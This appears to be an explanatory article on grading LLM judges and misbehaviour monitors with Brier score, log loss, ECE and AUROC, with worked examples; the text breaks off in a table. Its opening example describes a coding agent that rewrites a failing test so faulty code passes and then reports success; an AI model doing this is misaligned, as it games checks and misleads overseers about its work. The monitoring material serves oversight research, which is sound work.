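# The Brier score and calibration in training LLM judges, and what a gain in AUROC leaves unseen

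## What an LLM judge's score is, and the ways to grade it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the output of another AI system. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, mark answers that no simple program can mark, and supply the reward signal for training other models. A monitor is a judge that looks for misbehaviour in the outputs or actions of an AI system. That system is often an agent, a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a command line.

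Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes, then reports success. A monitor reads the transcript (the record of the agent's messages and commands) and outputs a score of 0.9. Scores range from 0 to 1, and users read them as the probability that the case is positive, which here means that the agent misbehaved. An engineer later checks the transcript and gives it a label of 1 if the agent misbehaved or 0 if it did not.

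Developers can't tell from a single label whether 0.9 was a good score, because about one in ten of the cases that a well-calibrated judge scores 0.9 will be negative. They therefore grade scores over a set of labelled cases, checking whether the scores match how often cases are positive (calibration) and whether positive cases score higher than negative ones (discrimination). A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If a judge's AUROC rises after training, it has become better at ranking positive cases above negative ones, but its scores may not be better calibrated.

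### Where the 0.9 comes from

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the judge to write one, which researchers call verbalised confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most written confidences fall on two or three values, such as 95 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. Written numbers also change from run to run. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate each response ten times with random sampling. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70–80% of the time, and some others only 40–50%. Those were quality ratings rather than probabilities, but a written probability is sampled in the same way.

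A developer can also skip the written answer and read the probabilities behind it. Before a language model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, put a yes/no question to the judge, add up the probability of all tokens that spell "yes", do the same for "no", and compute

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

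If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.72, the "no" tokens 0.08 and irrelevant tokens the remaining 0.20, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. On a rating scale, the score can similarly be the mean of the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared this mean with the most likely rating, which produced more ties than any other method in the comparison.

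Averaging the judge's verdicts over several runs is a cruder way to get a similar score. If nine of ten runs return "misbehaved", the score is 0.9. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one and allow only eleven distinct scores.

The last source is a probe, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes the text. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe to activations at the last token, with labels for whether the judge's verdict was right. Their probe therefore gives confidence in the judge's verdict, which you have to convert before comparing it with a monitor's score. The conversion is easy for a yes/no question. A verdict of "misbehaved" with confidence 0.9 becomes a score of 0.9, and "did not misbehave" with confidence 0.9 becomes 0.1.

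The same judge can give the same transcript a different score under each of these methods, so a claim about "the judge's calibration" is incomplete without the method used to get the score.

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated when they agree with observed frequencies. Take an invented monitor that has read 300 transcripts:

- 100 transcripts scored 0.1, of which 10 contain misbehaviour
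- 100 transcripts scored 0.5, of which 50 do
- 100 transcripts scored 0.9, of which 90 do

This monitor is calibrated. If only 60 of the last hundred contained misbehaviour, it would be overconfident there, because its scores would be more extreme than the frequencies justify. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, distinguish looser and stricter senses of the word. In the loosest, the average score matches the overall rate of positive cases. The example above meets a stricter standard, since the match holds at each level of the score. The strictest sense requires a match for every possible combination of a case's characteristics, and Van Calster and colleagues think nobody should aim for it. Even the middle standard takes a lot of data to check. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a precise calibration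 curve, and 200 confirmed instances of misbehaviour may be hard to find.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive from negative cases, whatever their absolute values. Another invented monitor reads four transcripts:

- the two with misbehaviour score 0.98 and 0.96
- the two without score 0.94 and 0.92
- in all four pairings, the transcript with misbehaviour scores higher

The discrimination is perfect, but anyone who took 0.92 as a probability would be badly misled. A monitor can also be calibrated without discriminating. If half the transcripts in a set contain misbehaviour, a monitor that scores every one 0.5 is calibrated on that set but doesn't help anyone choose which transcript to open.

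A model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a medical example, a validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million UK patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so Framingham ranked patients very slightly better. But QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

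Accuracy is the share of cases whose scores fall on the right side of a threshold, usually 0.5. A monitor that gives every positive case 0.6 and every negative case 0.4 is 100% accurate but poorly calibrated, because its scores are far too close to 0.5. If 60% of the cases scored 0.6 are positive, those scores are calibrated, but classifying all of those cases as positive is wrong 40% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned as judges and their untuned versions had similar calibration despite different accuracy.

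Some judges don't give probabilities. A harm rubric might run from 0 for harmless to 1 for catastrophic, with 0.6 for serious but reversible damage. A 0.6 on that rubric implies no frequency, and the judge's confidence that the damage was of exactly that degree may be high. One can still test whether harmful cases get higher ratings than harmless ones, since this uses only the order of the ratings. Comparing the 0.6 with the share of positive labels makes no sense unless someone first redefines it as the probability of some event. When Girrbach and colleagues call quality ratings "poorly calibrated", they mean that the ratings bunch near the top of the scale, not that they fail to match frequencies. Qwen2.5 70B, for example, averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for the worse response of a pair.

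### The ROC curve, AUROC and ties

To act on a score, a user sets a threshold and flags every case whose score is at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that are flagged. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. AUROC is the area under that curve. It is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a score that perfectly separates positive from negative cases.

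The same area has a reading in terms of pairs. Draw a positive case with score s⁺ and a negative case with score s⁻, both at random. Then

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged.

The half weight for ties matters a lot when a judge writes only a few distinct numbers. Suppose the underlying scores are 0.97, 0.93 and 0.62 for three positive cases and 0.91, 0.40 and 0.15 for three negative ones. The positive case wins 8 of the 9 pairings, for an AUROC of 0.89. If the judge writes only 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, whichever is nearest, the positive cases become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the negative ones become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and three wins turn into ties. AUROC drops to 6.5 / 9, or 0.72. It is also no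 longer simply the probability that a positive case scores higher. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* (Jiménez‐Valverde, 2025) gives the same warning about coarse scores in ecology. On the ROC curve, ties appear as diagonal segments, and the user has no threshold to choose within them.

LLM judges often give two responses the same score. Girrbach and colleagues compared ratings on a 1–5 scale with GPT-4's preference between two responses. Llama 3 70B rated the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and higher or equal in 92.6%, so over 40% of the pairs were ties. On a 1–10 scale, ties fell to about 27%. If training gets a judge to break such ties, for example by writing 0.87 and 0.93 where it used to write 0.9 twice, AUROC can rise because the judge now writes down distinctions that were already present in its token probabilities.

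AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a fixed share of errors in the data, AUROC is a linear function of the share of errors a reviewer catches, averaged over every review budget from 0 to 100%, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. With Qwen2.5 on school mathematics problems, their AUROC comparison did not establish a difference between a probe and the yes/no-token score. Yet a reviewer who could check only 5% of answers would have caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors with the probe.

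Partial AUROC deals with this by measuring only the area under the curve at low false-positive rates, say from 0 to 1%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average true-positive rate within it. For example, monitor A might score half of all misbehaviour above every innocent transcript but be unable to separate the other half from innocent ones. Monitor B might score half of the innocent transcripts below all misbehaviour but be unable to separate the rest from misbehaviour. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches about half of the misbehaviour and B catches 2%.

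### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, ECE. Sort the N cases into bins by score. For each bin m, with nₘ cases, take the gap between the average score and the share of positive labels, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × | share of positives in bin m − average score in bin m |.

Suppose a judge gives 80 transcripts a score of 0.1, and 8 of them contain misbehaviour, while it gives another 20 a score of 0.9, and 12 of them do. The misbehaviour rates are 0.1 and 0.6, so the gaps between score and rate are 0 and 0.3, and ECE is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

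ECE depends on the choice of bins because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose ten transcripts score 0.6 and nine of them are positive, while another ten score 0.9 and six of them are positive. One bin from 0.5 to 1 has an average score of 0.75 and 75% positives, so ECE is 0. Two narrower bins have gaps of 0.3 each, so ECE is 0.3. The effect is usually smaller in real data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports ECE between 0.133 and 0.156 for the same confidences under five binning rules, and the ranking of those confidences against two corrected versions was the same under all five. *Rescaling confidence* found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test. It attributes them to written confidences that cluster on a few values, so that a small shift in a bin's edge moves many cases at once. Very narrow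 bins hold few cases each, so chance alone opens a gap. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a squared version of ECE, this bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

A low ECE can also come from scores that hardly vary. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a model that always reports high confidence can get a low ECE when its accuracy is high. Radharapu and colleagues found something similar. For one fine-tuned 8B judge, the ECE of written confidence was 0.263 on a hard benchmark, JudgeBench, and 0.007 on the easier RewardBench. They attribute the good results for written confidence on RewardBench to the judges' higher accuracy there. A monitor can get a low ECE from uniformly low scores when positive cases are rare. If the base rate (the share of positive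 cases) is 1%, a monitor that writes 0.01 for every case has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

ECE makes scores from different sources comparable. For a Llama 70B judge on a benchmark of correctness judgments, Radharapu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.131 for written confidence, 0.208 for the share of agreeing samples and 0.025 for the probe. They had trained the probe on the same kind of data as that benchmark. On RewardBench, the probe's ECE was 0.067, worse than the 0.045 for written confidence.

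### How developers train a judge

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target texts. For a judge, each example is a transcript and the text the judge should have written, such as "yes" or "0.9". The loss for each target token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The loss treats numbers as text, so if the target ends in 9, putting probability on 8 raises the loss as much as putting the same probability on 1, even though 8 is closer to 9.

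Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs and needs no target text. A reward function assigns each output a number, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The model therefore learns to write whatever raises the average reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check, such as whether a mathematical result equals the reference or a program passes its tests. For a judge, the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. If the judge also writes a probability, the probability doesn't affect the reward unless the developer adds a term for it, for example the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the label.

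Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an RL method that decides how good a reward is by comparison. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm computes for each one an advantage,

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a judge reads one transcript four times and three of the verdicts match the label, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. When all four verdicts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that transcript.

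## The Brier score and other proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome. The Brier score, the best known, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that marking systems led forecasters to hedge, forecasting something other than what they expected because it earned better marks. He proposed a measure that nobody could expect to improve by misreporting a belief. For a yes/no question, its usual form today is the mean squared difference between score and label,

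Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the judge's score for case i and yᵢ is the label. A monitor that gives 0.9 to a transcript with misbehaviour has a loss of 0.01 on that transcript. The same 0.9 on an innocent transcript has a loss of 0.81. Lower is better, and the range is 0 to 1. Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

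### Why the true probability has the lowest expected loss

Suppose that a case is positive with probability p and the judge reports q. The loss is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only at q = p. Reporting p therefore gives the lowest expected loss, and any other report adds (q − p)² to it. If p is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 and a report of 1 has 0.30, which is 0.09 more. An individual transcript either contains misbehaviour or doesn't, so p here means the share that contain misbehaviour among all transcripts that look the same to the judge.

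The Brier score has to square the distance between q and y to be proper. If the loss were the plain distance |q − y|, the expected loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is a straight line in q, so its lowest point would be at q = 0 or q = 1. With p = 0.7, the expected loss would be 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1, and training on this loss would push every score towards 0 or 1. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that among all powers of the distance only the square makes the true probability the best report.

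A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability always minimizes expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition in terms of rewards and trace the idea back at least to 1952. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 are both above the 0.5 threshold, so both predict the positive class and are wrong 30% of the time. Training for accuracy alone therefore does nothing to move a score from 0.99 to 0.7.

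There are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, and a plot of the lowest possible expected loss against p shows why. For the Brier score, the plot is the arch p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. A report of q fixes one loss for each label, so its expected loss is a straight line in p, from the loss for a negative label at p = 0 to the loss for a positive label at p = 1. The line touches the arch at p = q and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between them is the extra expected loss from reporting q when the true probability is p.

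Any other arch that curves downwards all the way also gives a strictly proper scoring rule. The two losses are the heights of the tangent at q, measured at the two ends of the arch. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version of this result, which they attribute to John McCarthy and Leonard Savage. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper scoring rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956. Savage's 1971 paper used them as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, in which a person's probability is whatever a proper scoring rule would lead them to report.

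### The logarithmic and spherical scores

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln q for a positive case and −ln(1 − q) for a negative one. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss of this form for every token. Misreporting costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural ones.

The spherical score is a reward, so higher is better. It equals the probability the judge gave to the actual label, divided by r = √(q² + (1 − q)²), the length of the pair (q, 1 − q). A report of q = 0.9 scores 0.994 on a positive case and 0.110 on a negative one. Dividing by r puts every report on a circle of radius 1, so the expected reward is largest when the report points in the same direction as (p, 1 − p), which happens only at q = p.

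### How a weight on thresholds generates each rule

All of these rules have their lowest expected loss at the true probability, but they penalize a given error by different amounts. Buja and colleagues explain the differences through the decisions people make with a score. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of c and a missed case has a loss of 1 − c, scaled so that the two add up to 1. If p is the probability that a case is positive, flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of p(1 − c). Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever p is above c, so c is the threshold the user should set. If a false alarm takes one hour of an engineer's time and a missed case takes 99 hours, the threshold is 0.01.

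A report of q in place of p harms only the users whose thresholds lie between p and q. Everyone else makes the decision they would have made with the true probability. A user with threshold c between the two makes the wrong decision and loses |c − p| on average. A proper scoring rule adds up these losses over all thresholds with some weight ω(c), so the extra loss from misreporting is

∫ |c − p| ω(c) dc, taken over thresholds between p and q.

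With a constant weight of 2, the integral is (q − p)², which matches the earlier Brier result. Buja and colleagues credit the most general form of this representation to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). That paper's method for comparing forecasters includes proper scoring rules and simple two-way decisions as special cases. The table gives the spherical score as a loss, 1 minus the reward.

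| Rule | Loss on a positive case | Loss on a negative case | Weight at threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² | 2 |
| Logarithmic | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | 1 / (c(1 − c)) |
| Spherical | 1 − q/r | 1 − (1 − q)/r | 1 / (c² + (1 − c)²)^(3/2) |
| Accuracy | 1 if q ≤ 0.5, else 0 | 1 if q > 0.5, else 0 | all of it at 0.5 |

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The spherical score puts nearly three times as much weight on a threshold of 0.5 as on thresholds near 0 or 1. The weight of the log loss grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1.

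Buja and colleagues put most of these rules into one family by using the weight

ω(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1),

which has the shape of a beta distribution. Setting α = β = 0 gives the log loss, and α = β = 1 gives the Brier score up to a factor of 2. As α and β grow together, the weight gathers around 0.5 and the rule approaches accuracy. When both are positive, the average threshold under this weight is α/(α + β), so a developer can move the emphasis to the thresholds that matter. For a threshold of 0.01, one choice is α = 1 and β = 99, which puts about 95% of the weight below 0.03. The drawback is that hardly any weight remains above 0.1, so the loss barely changes between a score of 0.2 and a score of 0.9. Buja and colleagues expect such tailoring to help most with simple models that can't fit the true probabilities everywhere, such as linear ones, and to help flexible models less. An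 LLM is a very flexible model, though a linear probe on its activations is not.

### Brier and log loss when misbehaviour is rare

Suppose that one in a thousand transcripts of some kind contains misbehaviour and a monitor gives each of them a score of 0.01. Someone who adds up the scores over a million such transcripts will expect 10,000 cases and find about 1,000. The extra Brier loss is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The extra log loss is

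0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067 nats.

One can't compare these two numbers directly, because multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant changes its size but not which report is best. It is fairer to compare each with the loss that would remain if the monitor had reported 0.001, which is 0.000999 for Brier and 0.0079 for log loss. The tenfold error raises the Brier loss by 8% and the log loss by 85%. One can also compare the tenfold error with a report of 0.509 when the truth is 0.5. That report adds 0.000081 to the Brier loss, exactly as much as the tenfold error does, but it adds 0.00016 nats to the log loss, about a fortieth of what the tenfold error adds.

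The weights explain this. Between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01, the log loss weight falls from about 1,000 to about 100, while the Brier weight stays at 2. The log loss also depends on the direction of the error. If the true probability is 0.01 and the monitor reports 0.001, the extra log loss is 0.0141 nats, about twice that of the opposite error, while the extra Brier loss is 0.000081 in both cases. A developer who compares monitors by Brier score alone may therefore see almost no difference between one that estimates the probability of rare misbehaviour correctly and one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

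A drawback of the log loss is that it has no upper limit. A judge that gives a positive case a score of 0 has an infinite loss, however good its other scores are, and a judge that writes its scores as text can easily write 0. Wrong labels can also distort the log loss. Suppose 1,000 transcripts are all innocent, but a reviewer mistakenly labels one as misbehaviour. Monitor A gives every transcript 0.000001, and monitor B gives every transcript 0.001. A's scores are closer to the truth, but its average log loss is 0.0138 and B's is 0.0079, so a single bad label makes A look much worse. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.001000 for A and 0.000999 for B.

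Developers can cap the log loss by clipping scores. Clipping to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, for example, limits the loss on any one prediction to 6.9. But a monitor's scores cannot then fall below one in a thousand, and for very rare misbehaviour the probabilities that matter may be lower than that. Buja and colleagues also warn that when a model is too simple to fit the data, log loss's heavy weight on extreme probabilities can lead to poor decisions at both ends of the scale.

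For a monitor of rare misbehaviour, log loss seems better than the Brier score for comparing small probabilities, provided the labels are accurate and no score is exactly 0 or 1. The Brier score is safer with noisy labels, but scores near zero then need a separate check.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His formula follows from the algebra used to prove that the score is proper.

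Group the cases by score. Group k holds nₖ cases that all have the score qₖ, and a share fₖ of them is positive. Within the group, the average loss is fₖ(1 − qₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)qₖ², which equals (qₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ) by the same steps as before. Averaged over all groups, the Brier score is

Σₖ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − fₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ).

Now let f be the base rate. The second sum equals f(1 − f) minus the average squared distance between fₖ and f. The result is

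Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between a score and the share of positive cases at that score. Lower is better, despite the name, and zero means perfect calibration. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps. Resolution measures how far the positive shares at different scores lie from the base rate, so higher is better. It doesn't depend on the values of the scores, so a monitor that gives one group 0.2 and another 0.3 has the same resolution as one that gives the same two groups 0.01 and 0.99. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every judge on a given set of cases. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the cases are positive.

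The overconfident version of the earlier monitor gives scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 100 transcripts each, of which 10, 50 and 60 respectively contain misbehaviour. The base rate is 120/300 = 0.4.

- Reliability is (0² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.030.
- Resolution is (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2²)/3 = 0.047.
- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240.

The Brier score is 0.030 − 0.047 + 0.240 = 0.223. If the developer replaced every 0.9 with 0.6, reliability would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.193.

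A monitor that gives every transcript the base rate as its score has only one group. That score matches the group's frequency, so reliability is zero. The group's frequency is also the base rate, so resolution is zero too, and the Brier score equals the uncertainty, f(1 − f). Brier showed that the best constant forecast is the observed frequency. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.21 in today's form. The forecasters' actual probabilities, which varied between occasions, had a Brier score of 0.095.

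A low Brier score can look impressive when positive cases are rare, so the constant monitor is a useful reference. At a base rate of 1%, it gives every transcript 0.01 and has a Brier score of 0.0099. Forecasters often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to that of a reference forecast. With the constant monitor as the reference, the skill score equals (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty, and a Brier score of 0.0079 at this base rate means a skill of about 20%. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, though Murphy showed that the gain from hedging under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

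*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split of the Brier score to proper scores in general and proves that a forecast that is better informed, in a precise sense, has better resolution.

### A decomposition without bins

Murphy's formula works well for a judge that gives only a few distinct scores. Scores computed from token probabilities may differ for every transcript, so that each group holds a single case. The share of positive cases in each group is then 0 or 1, so for any judge, reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals the uncertainty. The usual solution is to group similar scores into bins. But because scores vary within a bin, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, and they depend on the bin boundaries, as ECE does.

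*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) expresses reliability and resolution as average differences between Brier scores. Its derivation replaces each score with the share of positive cases in its group. Reliability is how much this correction lowers the Brier score, and resolution is how much lower the corrected scores' Brier score is than that of a constant forecast at the base rate. This suggests an alternative to grouping, since any sensible method of correcting the scores can be used instead.

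Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) use isotonic regression for this step in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, in a method they call CORP. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts by giving each case its own label as its corrected score. Whenever a lower-scoring block of cases has a higher corrected score than the next block, it merges the two and gives every case in the merged block their average label. It stops when the corrected scores never fall as the original scores rise. The data determine the bins, so two people with the same data get the same result.

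For example, suppose six cases have scores of 0.15, 0.40, 0.62, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.97 and labels of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the third and fourth labels are out of order, so the algorithm merges those two cases, and the corrected scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The Brier score is 0.193 for the original scores, 0.083 for the corrected ones and 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5.

- Miscalibration, which replaces reliability, is 0.193 − 0.083 = 0.110.
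- Discrimination, which replaces resolution, is 0.25 − 0.083 = 0.167.
- Uncertainty is 0.25.

The corrected scores depend only on the labels and the order of the original scores, so the discrimination term, like AUROC, doesn't change if the original scores change but their order stays the same. With few cases, the algorithm fits chance patterns in the labels, which inflates both the miscalibration and discrimination terms. Even a perfectly calibrated judge will usually show some miscalibration on a small set, and six cases are far too few for a real evaluation.

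### A lower Brier score can come with worse calibration

A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, though people often read it that way. In the decomposition, uncertainty is constant for a fixed set of cases, so the score falls whenever resolution improves by more than reliability, the calibration term, worsens.

Suppose that half of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. Before training, a monitor assigns a probability of 0.3 to 500 of them and 0.7 to the rest, and 30% of the first group and 70% of the second contain misbehaviour. After training, it sorts the transcripts better, but its probabilities are far too extreme. It assigns 0.02 to 500 transcripts and 0.98 to the rest, while 15% of the first group and 85% of the second contain misbehaviour.

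| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0 |
| After training | 0.017 | 0.123 | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.13 |

The Brier score falls by almost a third even though calibration goes from perfect to poor. Conversely, if the developer replaced all of the trained monitor's scores with 0.5, calibration would be perfect again but the Brier score would rise to 0.25.

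In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version of that replacement. A developer can set the confidence of every "malignant" verdict from a medical classifier to the share of such verdicts that were right on earlier data, and do the same for "benign". Confidence then matches how often the verdicts are right, but it no longer separates right from wrong verdicts of the same kind. They also argue that calibration and discrimination can both improve when the total error falls. The two must trade off only if the total error stays constant, because reliability and resolution then have to rise or fall together. On an image classification task with unequal class sizes, they added a loss that separates right from wrong predictions to an existing calibration method. AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.950 and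 ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.079. When they added the loss to another method, AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964, but ECE also rose, from 0.061 to 0.188.

Comparisons between different sets of cases are even less informative, because the uncertainty differs too. A monitor that gives every transcript 0.03 at a base rate of 1% overstates the risk threefold, but its Brier score of 0.0103 is lower than the 0.25 of a calibrated monitor that gives every transcript 0.5 at a base rate of 50%.

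The Brier score gives definite information about calibration in two situations. The first is when a developer changes the scores after training with a function that keeps their order and merges none of them. Resolution can't change, so any fall in the Brier score on the same cases comes from better reliability. The second is when the Brier score is very low, which limits how bad calibration can be. Reliability can't exceed the Brier score, so ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. A Brier score of 0.01 therefore guarantees an ECE of at most 0.1. At a base rate of 1%, however, an average gap of 0.1 would be ten times the base rate, so the guarantee is of little use for a monitor of rare misbehaviour.

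## How ranking can improve while calibration gets worse

The Brier score can hide worse calibration, but it still depends on the values of the scores, while AUROC depends only on their order. A monitor can therefore become badly overconfident without any change in its AUROC, and training that improves the ranking can also make calibration worse.

### Why AUROC misses any change that keeps the order

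Take an invented monitor that has read 1,000 transcripts. Half of them contain misbehaviour ("bad") and half don't ("benign").

| Score | Bad | Benign | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 360 | 10% |

The monitor is calibrated. To get its AUROC, compare each bad transcript with each benign one, which makes 250,000 pairs. A bad transcript with a score of 0.9 beats 460 benign ones and ties with 40, so it earns 460 + 20 = 480 points. One with a score of 0.5 earns 410, and one with a score of 0.1 earns 180. The AUROC is

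(360 × 480 + 100 × 410 + 40 × 180) / 250,000 = 0.884.

Now suppose someone squares the odds of every score. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1, or 0.988. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.012, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The transcripts keep the same order, including any ties, so the AUROC is still 0.884. But ECE rises from 0 to 0.07, and the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.128.

The same holds for any strictly increasing function g, because g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, and g(a) = g(b) exactly when a = b. Each pair earns the same points as before, so the total can't change. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) proves the result this way and adds that the Brier score can rise, fall or stay the same under such a function. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes that the whole ROC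 curve stays the same, since for every threshold on the old scores there is one on the new scores that flags the same cases. Partial AUROC is computed from that curve, so it doesn't reflect changes in the Brier score either.

It also follows that correcting the scores with such a function can't repair a poor ranking. For that problem, *proxymate* (2026), which covers how to diagnose flawed proxy measures, recommends retraining, new input features or a different model.

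The function has to be strictly increasing to guarantee that AUROC stays the same. A function that merges different scores, as rounding does, creates ties that can change AUROC, though the effect may be tiny. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), strictly increasing corrections left all 140 AUROCs within single tasks exactly unchanged, and versions that could create ties changed them by at most about 0.0005.

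The same function must also apply to every case. *When, Not How Much* (2026) points out that a pooled ranking can change if groups of cases go through different functions. Suppose a monitor gives a bad coding transcript 0.8 and a benign one 0.6, and a bad web-browsing transcript 0.5 and a benign one 0.3. The ranking is perfect within each kind of task, but the bad browsing transcript scores below the benign coding one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. If training adds 0.25 to both browsing scores, the pooled AUROC rises to 1, although the monitor is no better at telling bad from benign within either task.

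The mix of tasks in pooled data can change which of two scoring methods looks better. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* examined 239 pairs of methods in which one had the higher AUROC in every task. For 66 of them, some mix of tasks gave the other method the higher pooled AUROC. None reversed once each task's scores were on a common percentile scale. A developer who sees pooled AUROC rise should therefore check AUROC within each kind of task before concluding that the monitor separates cases better.

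### A monitor before and after training

Suppose a developer trains the monitor above with RL and tests it again on the same 1,000 transcripts. This time the order of the scores changes as well as their values.

| Score after RL | Bad | Benign | Share bad | Gap between score and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 380 | 40 | 90.5% | 0.0852 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 70 | 56.3% | 0.0375 |
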